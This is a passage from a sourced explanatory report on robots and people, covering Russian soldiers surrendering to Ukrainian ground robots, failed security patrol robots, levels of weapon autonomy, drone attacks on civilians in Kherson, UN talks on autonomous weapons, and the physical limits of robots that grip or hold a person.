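The brigade published its own account on 9 July, which is why many reports date the event to that month. Fratsyvir (2025) reported in the Kyiv Independent that, according to the brigade, drones guided the captives out of the combat zone and Ukrainian forces then took them into custody. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the robot launched a rocket and broadcast an order to surrender or die, and 17 Russians came out with their hands up. Both versions concern the same brigade and region, and both describe the capture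 as the first of its kind. The Post's version is better supported because its reporters examined footage and quoted several participants, although all of those participants belonged to the brigade claiming the success.

### An old operation announced as a new one

In April 2026, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that, for the first time in the war, "an enemy position was taken exclusively by unmanned platforms", and that the soldiers holding it had surrendered. News organisations around the world reported this as a new event. Ars Technica's *Ukraine’s military robot surge aims to offset drone risks to humans* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the claim.

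Zelensky did not name the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggested it was a December 2025 assault north of Kharkiv, in which the Khartiya brigade used 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. But the Wall Street Journal's report on that assault mentioned no surrender, and a brigade spokesperson told the newspaper that soldiers who later entered the position found Russian corpses.

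Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) identified the event as the one that the Third Assault Brigade had publicised in July 2025. The wording supports this, since the English versions of the brigade's post and Zelensky's speech both describe an operation carried out "without infantry and without losses on our side". Zelensky's claim that it was a first would also be hard to explain if he meant an event in 2026, because Ukraine had already publicised two surrenders to ground robots by then. The April announcement should probably not count as a separate capture.

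### The January 2026 capture and the question of autonomy

The second of those surrenders became public on 27 January 2026, when the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid released a video of three Russian soldiers surrendering to its Droid TW-7.62, a tracked robot with a machine gun. The men approach one at a time with their hands raised, take off their equipment and lie face down. One has blood on him, and SOFX points out that another looks nervously at the sky after surrendering, apparently watching for a drone.

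Kohlmaier (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, cautioned that nobody could independently verify the video and that it did not show whether Ukrainian soldiers were nearby. Kohlmaier placed the event near Pokrovsk, but UNITED24 Media placed it in the Lyman sector, a different part of the front.

Reports also conflict about whether a person was controlling the robot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* called the event the first documented capture by an autonomous ground combat robot. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* described the same machine as remotely operated and quoted DevDroid's statement that "the mission was completed remotely".

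The evidence suggests that a person operated the robot remotely. The robot's AI can detect a target, lock onto it and track it as it moves, which helps an operator to aim. These functions don't include deciding where to drive, what to demand of the soldiers, or whether to accept their surrender. Euromaidan Press itself says later in its article that the robot works under remote supervision. The label "autonomous" seems to have been applied first to the aiming system and then to the whole mission.

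RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that ground robots are mostly still remotely operated, with autonomy limited to particular tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. John Hardie of the Foundation for the Defense of Democracies told reporters in February 2026 that ground robots need constant attention because autonomous navigation is still unreliable, according to Defense One. Aerial drones can at least fly themselves between set points.

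The three men may not have been alone with the robot. DevDroid's research director, Oleg Fedorishin, told Business Insider that he suspected soldiers were nearby and aerial drones had supported the mission, according to Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*. He wasn't sure, because Ukrainian units don't give manufacturers full details of their operations. He has a commercial interest in making the robot sound impressive, so his admission that it probably had help is more believable than his company's slogans.

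Fedorishin also gave a good reason to send a robot to meet a surrendering soldier. The soldier might attack whoever approaches or set off a grenade, and if a robot is sent, the worst result is the loss of the robot. This advantage holds even if infantry are waiting a few hundred metres away to take over.

### What makes soldiers give up

Some of these soldiers may not have known or cared that they were facing a robot. Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) cites a trainer in Ukraine's 131st reconnaissance battalion, who said the Russians decided to surrender after hearing a machine gun nearby. The gun was mounted on a ground robot.

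A platoon commander from the same battalion gave a fuller account of a capture that winter, possibly the same one, in 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026). Ukrainian scouts were searching a village when Russian soldiers opened fire and fatally wounded one of them. The scouts pulled back, and bomber drones, exploding drones and a robot with a heavy machine gun attacked for five to seven minutes. A scout group stayed close enough to communicate with the Russians, who began shouting that they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians took four or five prisoners.

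The commander thinks that a heavy machine gun firing from a distance destroys the will to resist, and that the robot is valuable because it carries a weapon too heavy for soldiers on foot. That is plausible, but the Russians were also under attack from the air, and enemy soldiers nearby could speak to them, so it is unclear from this case how they would have responded to a robot alone.

Ukraine has made the largest claim so far, of more than 250 prisoners, which Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) reported for CNN in October in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*. The commander of the Third Army Corps said his forces had airdropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 km behind Russian lines during one assault, and that operators controlled them from command centres in Ukrainian-held territory. CNN could not verify these claims or the accompanying video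 either.

In the video, dozens of prisoners walk through a forest in single file, closely guarded by Ukrainian soldiers who make them hold a roll call. Some of the men describe eating bark and grass and drinking from puddles after they ran out of supplies. Hunger could make soldiers surrender with or without robots behind them, so the total of 250 isn't a count of people captured by robots. The video also shows how much human labour a large group of prisoners requires, even when machines helped to defeat them.

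Soldiers surrendered to machines before there were armed ground robots. In a well-known case from 2022, a Russian soldier surrendered to an aerial drone, and Ukraine later organised such surrenders through a programme called "I Want to Live". A soldier could text ahead, wait for a drone at an agreed time and follow it out with his hands up. UNITED24 Media quotes the defence minister's claim that more than 100 Russians surrendered in the winter of 2026 after encounters with drone units. Many of these men wanted to leave the fighting. The programme promises food, medical care and treatment according to the Geneva Conventions, which a drone cannot provide.

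### Patrol robots on streets and at borders

Civilian patrol robots have much less power over the people they meet. In 2021, Singapore tested an autonomous robot called Xavier for three weeks in a shopping and residential district. The Star's *Singapore patrol robots stoke fears of surveillance state* (2021) describes the machines blasting warnings at people engaged in "undesirable social behaviour". The robot itself would have posed little threat to someone who ignored the warning and walked away. The privacy concerns were about what the authorities might do with the pictures it took.

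American security robots have a longer record. For 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, Proof News contacted customers and searched news articles, and found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The list is probably incomplete, because private companies can rent robots without any news coverage, but it does not suggest a growing use of robots to confine people.

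The customers' complaints are mostly about detection, which is the first step in confining someone. The city of Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year pilot after less than ten months because the robot patrolling its park had not identified any criminal incidents or led to any tickets or arrests. At San Antonio's airport, a robot struggled to scan badges and find its way around, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. On a mixed-use campus in Tempe, Arizona, a robot ordered a man to leave, and a video shows him outwitting it. He visited often and noticed that the robots later paused, looked at him and rolled slowly on instead of shouting at him.

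Knightscope, the company with the most contracts on the list, bought a firm of human security guards in 2026. Its chief executive said that neither technology nor people can do everything, "but the combination can be very powerful." The purchase suggests that customers want a person who can step in after a robot detects something.

A patrol robot may still lead indirectly to confinement if its pictures help police find and arrest someone. Three robots in a parking garage in Salem, Oregon, recorded number plates and shared data with the police. Brian Hofer of the privacy group Secure Justice argues that such robots are building "a mass surveillance system that is impossible to hide from". His fear is reasonable for the dense network of cameras, mobile or fixed, that could develop, but it applies less well to the robots in the survey. The same investigation contains evidence that many of them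 detected little of use and soon disappeared.

US officials have also reportedly shown interest in using humanoid robots for border patrol. A robot that walks along a fence and reports what it sees would serve as another mobile camera. If an agency wanted the robot to stop people, it would also have to decide what the robot may do when someone doesn't stop.

### Can a threat alone hold somebody?

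The division of labour in these cases is fairly consistent:

| Case | What the machine did | What people or buildings did |
|---|---|---|
| PROTECT in Singapore (as planned) | Streams video, gives warnings and sprays irritant on command | Officers judge the situation and seize inmates, walls keep them in, staff feed and treat them |
| Kharkiv region, June 2025 | A ground robot threatened to explode and an aerial drone showed the way | Operators steered both machines, soldiers took the captives into custody |
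| Droid TW-7.62, January 2026 | Threatened three men with a machine gun | An operator controlled the robot, Ukrainian forces took the men into custody |
| US security robots | Filmed people and sometimes ordered them to leave | Guards and police decided whether to act |

No machine in the table gripped anybody or kept a captive alive. The robots mostly watched and threatened while others confined people, but a threat can itself confine. The three men who lay down in front of the Droid were confined for as long as they believed it would shoot them with its machine gun if they got up. UNITED24 Media reported that the robot, operated remotely by a person, guided them until Ukrainian forces took them into custody. If that is accurate, the robot confined them for a time.

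Another DevDroid robot, the Droid TW 12.7, reportedly held a position for 45 days without infantry beside it. According to Kohlmaier, its task was to control a crossroads that Russian troops occasionally used. A machine gun that covers the only road to a place can stop people from leaving in much the same way as it stops them from entering, so a force with several such robots might be able to confine people to a building for weeks without any robot touching them.

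Unlike soldiers, however, who can usually choose another route, trapped people have a strong reason to test the guard at night or in fog. The operators also need a working connection. RAND notes that jamming, weather and terrain can interrupt a radio link, and that a fibre-optic cable resists jamming but can snap and limits how far the robot can go. If the link fails, a remotely operated guard still blocks the way but its operators can't fire its gun, although the captives may not realise this. The people inside also need food, water and medical care, or the siege will slowly kill them.

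### People trapped in vehicles by accident

Cars can confine people without any threat, because their doors can shut people in. In September 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars from 2021 whose electronic door handles could stop working. Typically, a parent could not reopen a door after getting out or putting a child in the back seat. Four of the nine owners who complained said they broke a window to get in. The cars have manual releases inside, but a small child may not be able to use them.

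A machine confined someone by accident here, but it was hardly a robot in any meaningful sense, because the suspected fault was in the power supply to the doors rather than in the software that helps the car drive. An ordinary car with the same handles could trap a child in the same way.

Driverless taxis could also confine people, because a passenger cannot safely get out while the car is moving. In January 2025, news organisations reported that a man's Waymo taxi in Arizona had kept circling a parking lot while he worried about missing his flight. No one had chosen to hold him, but the car went on circling for several minutes while he was on the phone with a company representative who wanted to let him out.

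People can also trap a robot's passenger by exploiting its safety programming. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo taxi and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed still because it was programmed not to drive into them. The woman could have opened the door, but the men were outside. A human driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or edged forward until they moved.

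## When a robot kills on purpose, who makes the decision?

Killing someone, like confining them, involves several tasks, and a machine can do some of them while a person does the rest. Suppose a drone crew is looking for ammunition trucks behind enemy lines. A person or machine has to find a vehicle, identify it as an ammunition truck, decide to attack it, and strike. Headline writers may call a weapon "autonomous" when a machine does any of these steps.

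### Four degrees of automation

In remote operation, the pilot finds the truck on a video feed, decides to attack it and steers the drone or releases its bomb.

With automatic guidance, the pilot still picks the target, but software carries out the strike. The pilot marks a truck on a screen, and the drone follows the marked shape and flies into it, even if the radio link fails on the way.

Under supervised selection, software picks the target and a person can stop the attack. Navies have long used guns that work this way to protect ships from missiles, which fly too fast for a sailor to aim at.

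Unsupervised selection means that no one can intervene after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, patrols an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the source. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, but they may not know which radar it will hit.

| Degree | Who picks the target? | What can a person still do? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | A person | Break off the attack until the last moment, if the link works | The Dallas police robot, the drones over Kherson |
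| Automatic guidance | A person | Sometimes nothing after marking the target | Ukrainian drones with target-locking software |
| Supervised selection | Software | Stop the attack, if there is time | Guns that defend ships against missiles |
| Unsupervised selection | Software | Nothing after launch | Harpy, and possibly the Kargu-2 in Libya |

Human supervision can be nominal when the supervisor has too little time to intervene. A soldier with half a second to press a stop button is in much the same position as the Uber operator in Tempe, whose car alerted her too late.

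*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The US Defense Department's similar definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. Neither definition covers a drone that merely follows a target its pilot has marked.

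Weapons that kill without anyone picking the victim are much older than AI. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, even after the fighting stops. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, recorded no civilian casualties from attacks during a temporary local cease-fire in the Kherson region, but mines still caused some. Unlike a mine, which stays where someone put it, a drone can search for people.

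### A bomb-disposal robot in Dallas

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and then took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police put about a pound (0.45 kg) of C-4 explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated the charge, killing him. This was the first known case of US police killing someone with a robot.

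Officers carried out every step of the attack by remote control, using the robot only to place a bomb where an officer might have been shot. The police chief, David Brown, said the other options would have put officers in grave danger. In 2018, a grand jury declined to charge those involved.

US law allows police to kill someone who poses a serious threat to officers or to others. Sending in a robot alone removes the danger to an officer in the corridor, so whether killing is justified depends on the danger to everyone else. Johnson had told negotiators he had planted bombs, which gave the police a reason not to wait, although searches of the area found none.

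Armies had been killing people remotely for years before Dallas. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, counted at least 430 US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018 and estimated that they killed between 2,515 and 4,026 people. Crews watched the targets on video and fired the missiles. They sometimes killed the wrong people, but a human made each decision to fire.

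### Drones over Kherson

Drones far cheaper than those aircraft have given small units the same ability. The most detailed investigation of such killings is the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025), on Russian attacks on civilians in Ukrainian-held parts of Kherson Province from July 2024 onwards. The commission interviewed 91 people, examined more than 300 videos and established where 124 of them were filmed.

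Russian units across the Dnipro River mostly used commercial drones they had modified to drop explosives. A pilot followed a person through the drone's camera, aimed and released the charge. In January 2025, a 47-year-old woman in Antonivka was walking her dog when two drones approached. She tried to hide under a bush, but explosives landed on both sides of her, leaving her with a concussion and shrapnel wounds. The pilots also attacked ambulances, often preventing them from reaching the injured.

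The cameras that pilots used to aim the drones also recorded the attacks. Telegram channels linked to the drone units published hundreds of these videos, some with music. Most attacks happened in daylight, and the footage showed that the pilots could see that their targets were civilians. The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes and murder as a crime against humanity. Ukraine's prosecutor general reported a toll of 146 dead and 1,405 injured in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

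The *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (October 2025) extended these findings to more than 300 km along the river. Local authorities counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured in three regions since July 2024. In some attacks on houses, one drone broke a hole in the roof, another dropped an explosive through it, and others hovered above to stop people from putting out the fire. One woman said she could not hang out her laundry because it would show the pilots that somebody lived there. The commission found that the attacks were part of a coordinated policy to drive civilians out.

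The casualty totals come from Ukrainian officials, and Russia did not answer 35 written requests from the commission. The commission also could not complete its investigation of Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas. These gaps make it hard to compare the two sides, but they matter less for determining who chose the victims in Kherson, because the videos came from the drones themselves and the commission found live-streaming cameras on every type of short-range drone used in the attacks. Its second report describes the drones as "remotely piloted".

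In October 2026, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 across Ukraine, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. That was 19% of the civilian casualties it recorded that month, while missiles and long-range drones caused 55%. The mission counts all short-range drones together, so its figures don't show how many had automatic guidance.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

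Claims that a robot has already hunted down people without human control often refer to one passage about the Libyan civil war, in a report that a panel of independent experts sent to the UN Security Council with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* describes fighting in March 2020 between forces of the internationally recognised government and those of Khalifa Haftar, a commander who controlled much of the east. As Haftar's fighters retreated, they came under attack from drones that included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM.

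The panel wrote that the fighters "were hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This wording suggests that the weapons selected targets without human supervision, but it does not establish that they did.

The word "or" leaves open which machine attacked whom. A drone programmed to work without a data link can also be flown by hand, and wreckage would show that a Kargu-2 had been there but not which mode it was in. Even if the drone attacked without a link, someone might have marked the target before the connection ended, and the drone might only have guided itself there. The panel also did not state whether anyone was hurt, as a news report in the AI Incident Database pointed out.

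STM's chief executive later told the newspaper Nikkei that the Kargu cannot select a target and attack unless an operator presses a button. He had an obvious interest in denying that the drone had killed people unsupervised. But weapons makers also have an interest in advertising autonomy, and STM's own marketing created some of the early belief in the drone's abilities. The Libyan case is still a plausible first use of an autonomous weapon against people, but no victim has been confirmed.

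### Machine selection in Ukraine

Ukraine is now the most important source of evidence, because both armies there use huge numbers of drones and jam each other's radio signals. A small attack drone often loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres, when it flies low and hills or buildings block the signal. Both sides have therefore added software that keeps the drone flying towards a target its pilot has already marked.

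Some drones are also claimed to select their own targets. In October 2023, New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company behind the Saker Scout drone said it had attacked targets on a small scale without human involvement. The company said the drone's software recognised military equipment such as tanks. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia's V2U drone could find and select targets by itself. Neither source is independent, because the company sells the drone and Ukraine is at war with Russia, and neither identified a particular person killed in this way.

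In late 2026, activists said that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in some instances but not widely, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called autonomous weapons "already a reality" and described their use as widespread and growing. The accounts may differ partly because its definition includes air-defence guns and radar-hunting drones, even when no person is the intended target.

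Armed ground vehicles are further than aerial drones from selecting targets on their own. The Droid TW-7.62, to which three Russian soldiers surrendered in January 2026, is operated remotely, with some help in aiming. Driving without an operator is also harder than flying without one, because a ground robot has to get past craters, mud and fallen trees.

### Why armies want more autonomy

Jamming is the strongest practical argument for autonomy. In a 2025 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If those figures are right, an army needs a quarter as many drones, or fewer, to hit the same number of targets. The estimate relies on information from people close to the Ukrainian programmes, and results will vary with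 the weather, the target and the jamming.

However, jamming is mostly a reason to automate guidance. A pilot who marks a tank before the link fails has still chosen the tank. Jamming justifies letting the machine choose the target only when the jammed area is so large that the pilot never sees the target. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable can sometimes avoid jamming without AI.

Speed is a better reason to let software choose, at least in air defence. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 15 km in 50 seconds. If ten arrive together, a crew that must approve each shot has five seconds per missile. The argument is much weaker for an attack on soldiers in a dugout, since they may stay there for days.

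Robots also keep soldiers away from enemy fire, but remotely operated robots already do much of this. If drones selected their own targets, an army could need fewer pilots, whom the enemy tries to kill, and one person could launch many drones. This would help a country short of soldiers, but it would also make it easier to kill more people.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually commit fewer unlawful killings than humans do. A robot has no fear or desire for revenge, and an army can risk losing one, so it does not need to shoot first when the situation is unclear. The attacks in Kherson give this argument some support, because the pilots saw civilians clearly and attacked them anyway. Software that reliably blocked attacks on civilians would have saved lives. But the army that ordered those attacks would also control the software, and could remove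 the restriction. No public battlefield data compare the errors of autonomous weapons with those of soldiers in similar conditions, so Arkin's claim remains a hypothesis.

### What could go wrong when software selects people

Accurate software can still pick out mostly the wrong people. Suppose a drone searches an area where a share p of the people are soldiers. Its software correctly flags a share s of the soldiers and wrongly flags a share f of the civilians. The share of flagged people who really are soldiers is then

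ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Consider a hypothetical example in which software flags 95% of soldiers and mistakenly flags 2% of civilians. In a town with 20 soldiers and 980 civilians, it would flag 19 soldiers and about 20 civilians. In a trench system with 980 soldiers and 20 civilians, it would flag 931 soldiers and probably no civilians. A successful test at the front is therefore poor evidence that a weapon is safe in a town.

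A machine working alone would have to do more than recognise soldiers, because the law of war forbids attacks on those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The Russian soldiers who held up a cardboard sign in June 2025 survived because an aerial drone's crew saw and understood it. Without a crew, the machine itself would have to recognise a sign, a white cloth or a man crawling away, even in the dark or in smoke.

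People tend to trust a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, which researchers call automation bias. A human supervisor may therefore miss the errors that supporters of supervised selection expect them to catch. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

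Software that chooses targets for ordinary bombs raises the same concern. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some intelligence officers told the magazine they spent about 20 seconds checking each name, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, human approval did little more than confirm the software's choice.

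Another objection is that autonomy makes it easier to carry out many attacks. Kherson's governor claimed in August 2024 that Russian forces had carried out about 3,300 drone attacks on the region in 30 days, killing seven people and injuring 112. An army is unlikely to risk a crewed aircraft to chase one person on a bicycle, but it can easily spare a commercial drone. These attacks still required a pilot for each drone in the air. If drones selected their own targets without supervision, the number of attacks would depend mainly on how many drones an army could buy.

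Letting software choose targets would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In Kherson, the commission identified drone units, operators and commanders, and it inferred their intent from what they could see through the cameras. If software had picked the victims with nobody watching, a commander could claim to have expected it to attack only soldiers. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court generally have to prove intent and knowledge, and carelessness is usually not enough. Detailed logs of what the commander ordered and what the software detected could help, but the army being investigated would normally hold them.

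### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

As of December 2026, no treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain.

Governments have discussed more specific rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In March 2026, ThePrint reported that the draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

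Political support for a treaty was broad before the decisive meeting. In August, UN secretary-general António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross renewed their joint call for binding rules, as ABC News reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees proposed 30 days over two years instead.

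The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November with a weaker agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

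Both descriptions are fair. The governments have agreed for the first time to draft something, but any country that opposed binding rules in November can do so again in 2028. Some observers want supporters of binding rules to negotiate outside the convention, as governments did with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could set a standard without the major military powers, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

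The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. These rules would cover the Kargu-2 if it worked as the Libya panel described, but not the drones in Kherson, because pilots selected the victims. The law already prohibits those attacks, but there is no way to make Russia obey it.

### The US directive and armed police robots

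The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander could satisfy it by choosing the area, the duration and the type of target, if the weapon had passed the required tests.

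A U.S. Defense Department directive requires senior officials to approve most weapons that select their own targets, before development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

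The law of war does not govern ordinary policing, so police robots fall under different rules. In the United States, general limits on deadly force apply whether an officer uses a pistol or a robot, and some states and cities have added their own. North Dakota prohibited lethal weapons on police drones in 2015.

California law requires elected officials to approve their police department's policy on military equipment, and San Francisco's police wanted permission to kill with robots in extreme cases. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to allow it when there was an imminent risk to life that outweighed any other option, and only if a senior officer agreed. The police said they had no armed robots and no plans to fit robots with guns, but might use explosives against a violent suspect. After public protests, the board reversed its decision on 6 December, prohibited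 lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

The police were asking for the option Dallas had used, with an officer making every decision. A ban could lead to more deaths if a barricaded gunman were killing people and police had no other way to reach him. But such situations are rare, and a department that owns an armed robot may be tempted to use it when officers could wait or negotiate. The supervisors' reversal applied only to their city, so police elsewhere could still choose to allow armed robots.

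### How much of the killing people chose

People chose the victims, or at least the targets, in nearly all the well-documented killings. Officers chose Johnson, American crews chose whom to attack in Pakistan, and Russian pilots chose civilians in Kherson. These cases account for thousands of deaths. No public evidence from Libya or Ukraine identifies a person whom software selected and killed when nobody could intervene.

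We can't rule out that a drone has already killed someone it selected without human supervision. Video of a drone hitting a soldier looks much the same whether a pilot or software chose the target, and armies and manufacturers hold the logs that could be used to determine which it was. This may become harder to tell, because a drone with a camera and target-locking software already has much of the equipment it needs to select targets. An update could let it choose targets unsupervised, rather than only guide itself to them, without any visible change.

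A commander who launched a weapon to kill enemy soldiers would be directing the harm, even if it were confirmed that the weapon had selected its targets without supervision. The Libya panel did not claim that the Kargu-2 had acted against the wishes of the forces using it.

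## What can today's robots physically do to a person, and for how long?

The robots that killed people in Dallas and Kherson needed little physical ability because they only had to carry explosives to the right place. An unarmed robot has to rely on its own weight, speed and grip to hurt or hold someone, and a robot that guards people has to keep working for days.

### Flying, rolling and walking machines

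Small aerial drones are the hardest of these machines to escape, as the attacks in Kherson showed. But a drone in the air has nothing to brace itself against, so when it pushes a person it mostly pushes itself away. Carrying weight also drains its battery. The least power a drone needs to hover is

P = (mg)<sup>3/2</sup> / √(2ρA),

where m is its total mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of the air and A is the area its rotors sweep. If a load doubles the total mass, the power rises by a factor of 2<sup>3/2</sup>, or about 2.8. A battery that kept the empty drone up for 30 minutes would then last less than 11. A drone can track someone, threaten them or drop a grenade on them, but it cannot hold them down.

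Machines on wheels or tracks can carry much more, and they use no energy to stay upright. They can also injure people at low speed. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a robot as heavy as Singapore's PROTECT (510 kg) has about 500 joules of kinetic energy, and its motors might keep pressing a person against a wall after the impact. But many wheeled robots are easy to get away from in the open. The sidewalk delivery robots the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* drive at four miles (6.4 km) an hour, and stairs would stop them.

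Robot dogs can climb stairs and are steadier on four feet than humanoids are on two. However, they cannot grip anything without an arm mounted on their backs.

Humanoids have arms at the right height for doors, tools and people, but they can't operate for long. Lee contrasts the human body with a prototype that lasts an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, though these figures are illustrative and don't come from measuring a particular model. Humanoids' walking is improving. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), a market researcher's commentary on that year's humanoid half marathon in Beijing, reports significant advances over the 2025 race. A road race tests legs and batteries, so these results don't show whether robots' hands have improved.

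| Machine | How it could hurt someone | Could it block their way? | Could it grip them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aerial drone | Explosives, or a collision | Only by threatening them | No |
| Wheeled or tracked robot | A weapon, or its own weight | Yes, in a doorway or corridor | Only with an added arm |
| Robot dog | A weapon, or knocking them over | Briefly, in a narrow space | Only with an added arm |
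| Humanoid | A blow, a fall or a weapon | Yes, until someone pushes it over | Yes, but clumsily |

### Why hitting someone is easier than holding them

A blow lasts a fraction of a second. The robot has to reach the person with enough speed, and small errors of aim or force matter little if the purpose is to hurt. A robot can also hit someone by accident, as when a Unitree G1 reportedly struck a man while getting up from the ground.

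Holding a struggling person without injury means staying between two limits for as long as the struggle lasts. The grip must be too strong to escape and too weak to do damage. Suppose a robot squeezes a wrist from two sides with a force N on each side, and the person pulls with a force F. If μ is the coefficient of friction between the gripper and the skin, the wrist stays put only while

2μN ≥ F.

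If the person pulls with 300 newtons and the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, the robot has to squeeze with 300 newtons on each side. If sweat halves the friction, it has to squeeze with 600 newtons. A robot that always used 600 newtons would hold the wrist whether it was dry or sweaty, but could injure someone frail. A robot that used less force would have to detect the wrist slipping and tighten at once.

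People sense when an object starts to slip from their fingers without thinking about it. Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes the nerve endings that pick up the tiny vibrations of the slip. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares this with one robot hand advertised as having 17 touch sensors and another, from Unitree, with 94.

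Many robot hands are also weak. Inference Magazine gives a payload of 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, while an average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand. An adult who leans back with their whole weight could probably pull free of either of these research hands, but industrial grippers can be far stronger.

Balance is a further problem for humanoids. If a person pulls horizontally with force F at height h, a robot of mass m that stands rigidly starts to tip when

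Fh > mgb,

where b is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to its toes. For a 60 kg robot with b = 0.1 metres, held at a height of one metre, that takes 59 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 6 kg weight. By leaning back until b is 0.3 metres, the robot could resist 177 newtons, but then it may fall backwards when the person stops pulling. It would have to keep shifting its feet, as a wrestler does. A 500 kg wheeled machine with its wheels 0.4 metres from its centre of mass would not tip until the pull reached nearly 2,000 newtons.

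Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He explains that current humanoids are stiff and balance by using powerful motors to correct every wobble. If the correction fails and the robot falls, its legs are still moving fast and can hit someone hard, and its falling weight is also dangerous. A reader who appears to work for Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, replied in the comments under his essay that software can now make motors behave like springs. The reader called 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that could safely work beside people in industry.

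A robot could avoid some of these difficulties by using handcuffs, since a closed ring doesn't rely on friction to hold. It would still have to cuff someone who is fighting back. It would also have to tell whether the person is struggling to breathe or to escape, because people have died while officers held them face down.

### Brooks's case against dexterous humanoids

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, thinks better hands are a long way off. His 2025 essay argues against companies that expect humanoids to take over most manual work within a few years. That plan requires hands about as good as a person's, because humanoids are meant to do existing jobs without anyone redesigning them. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong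 and durable enough for industrial work.

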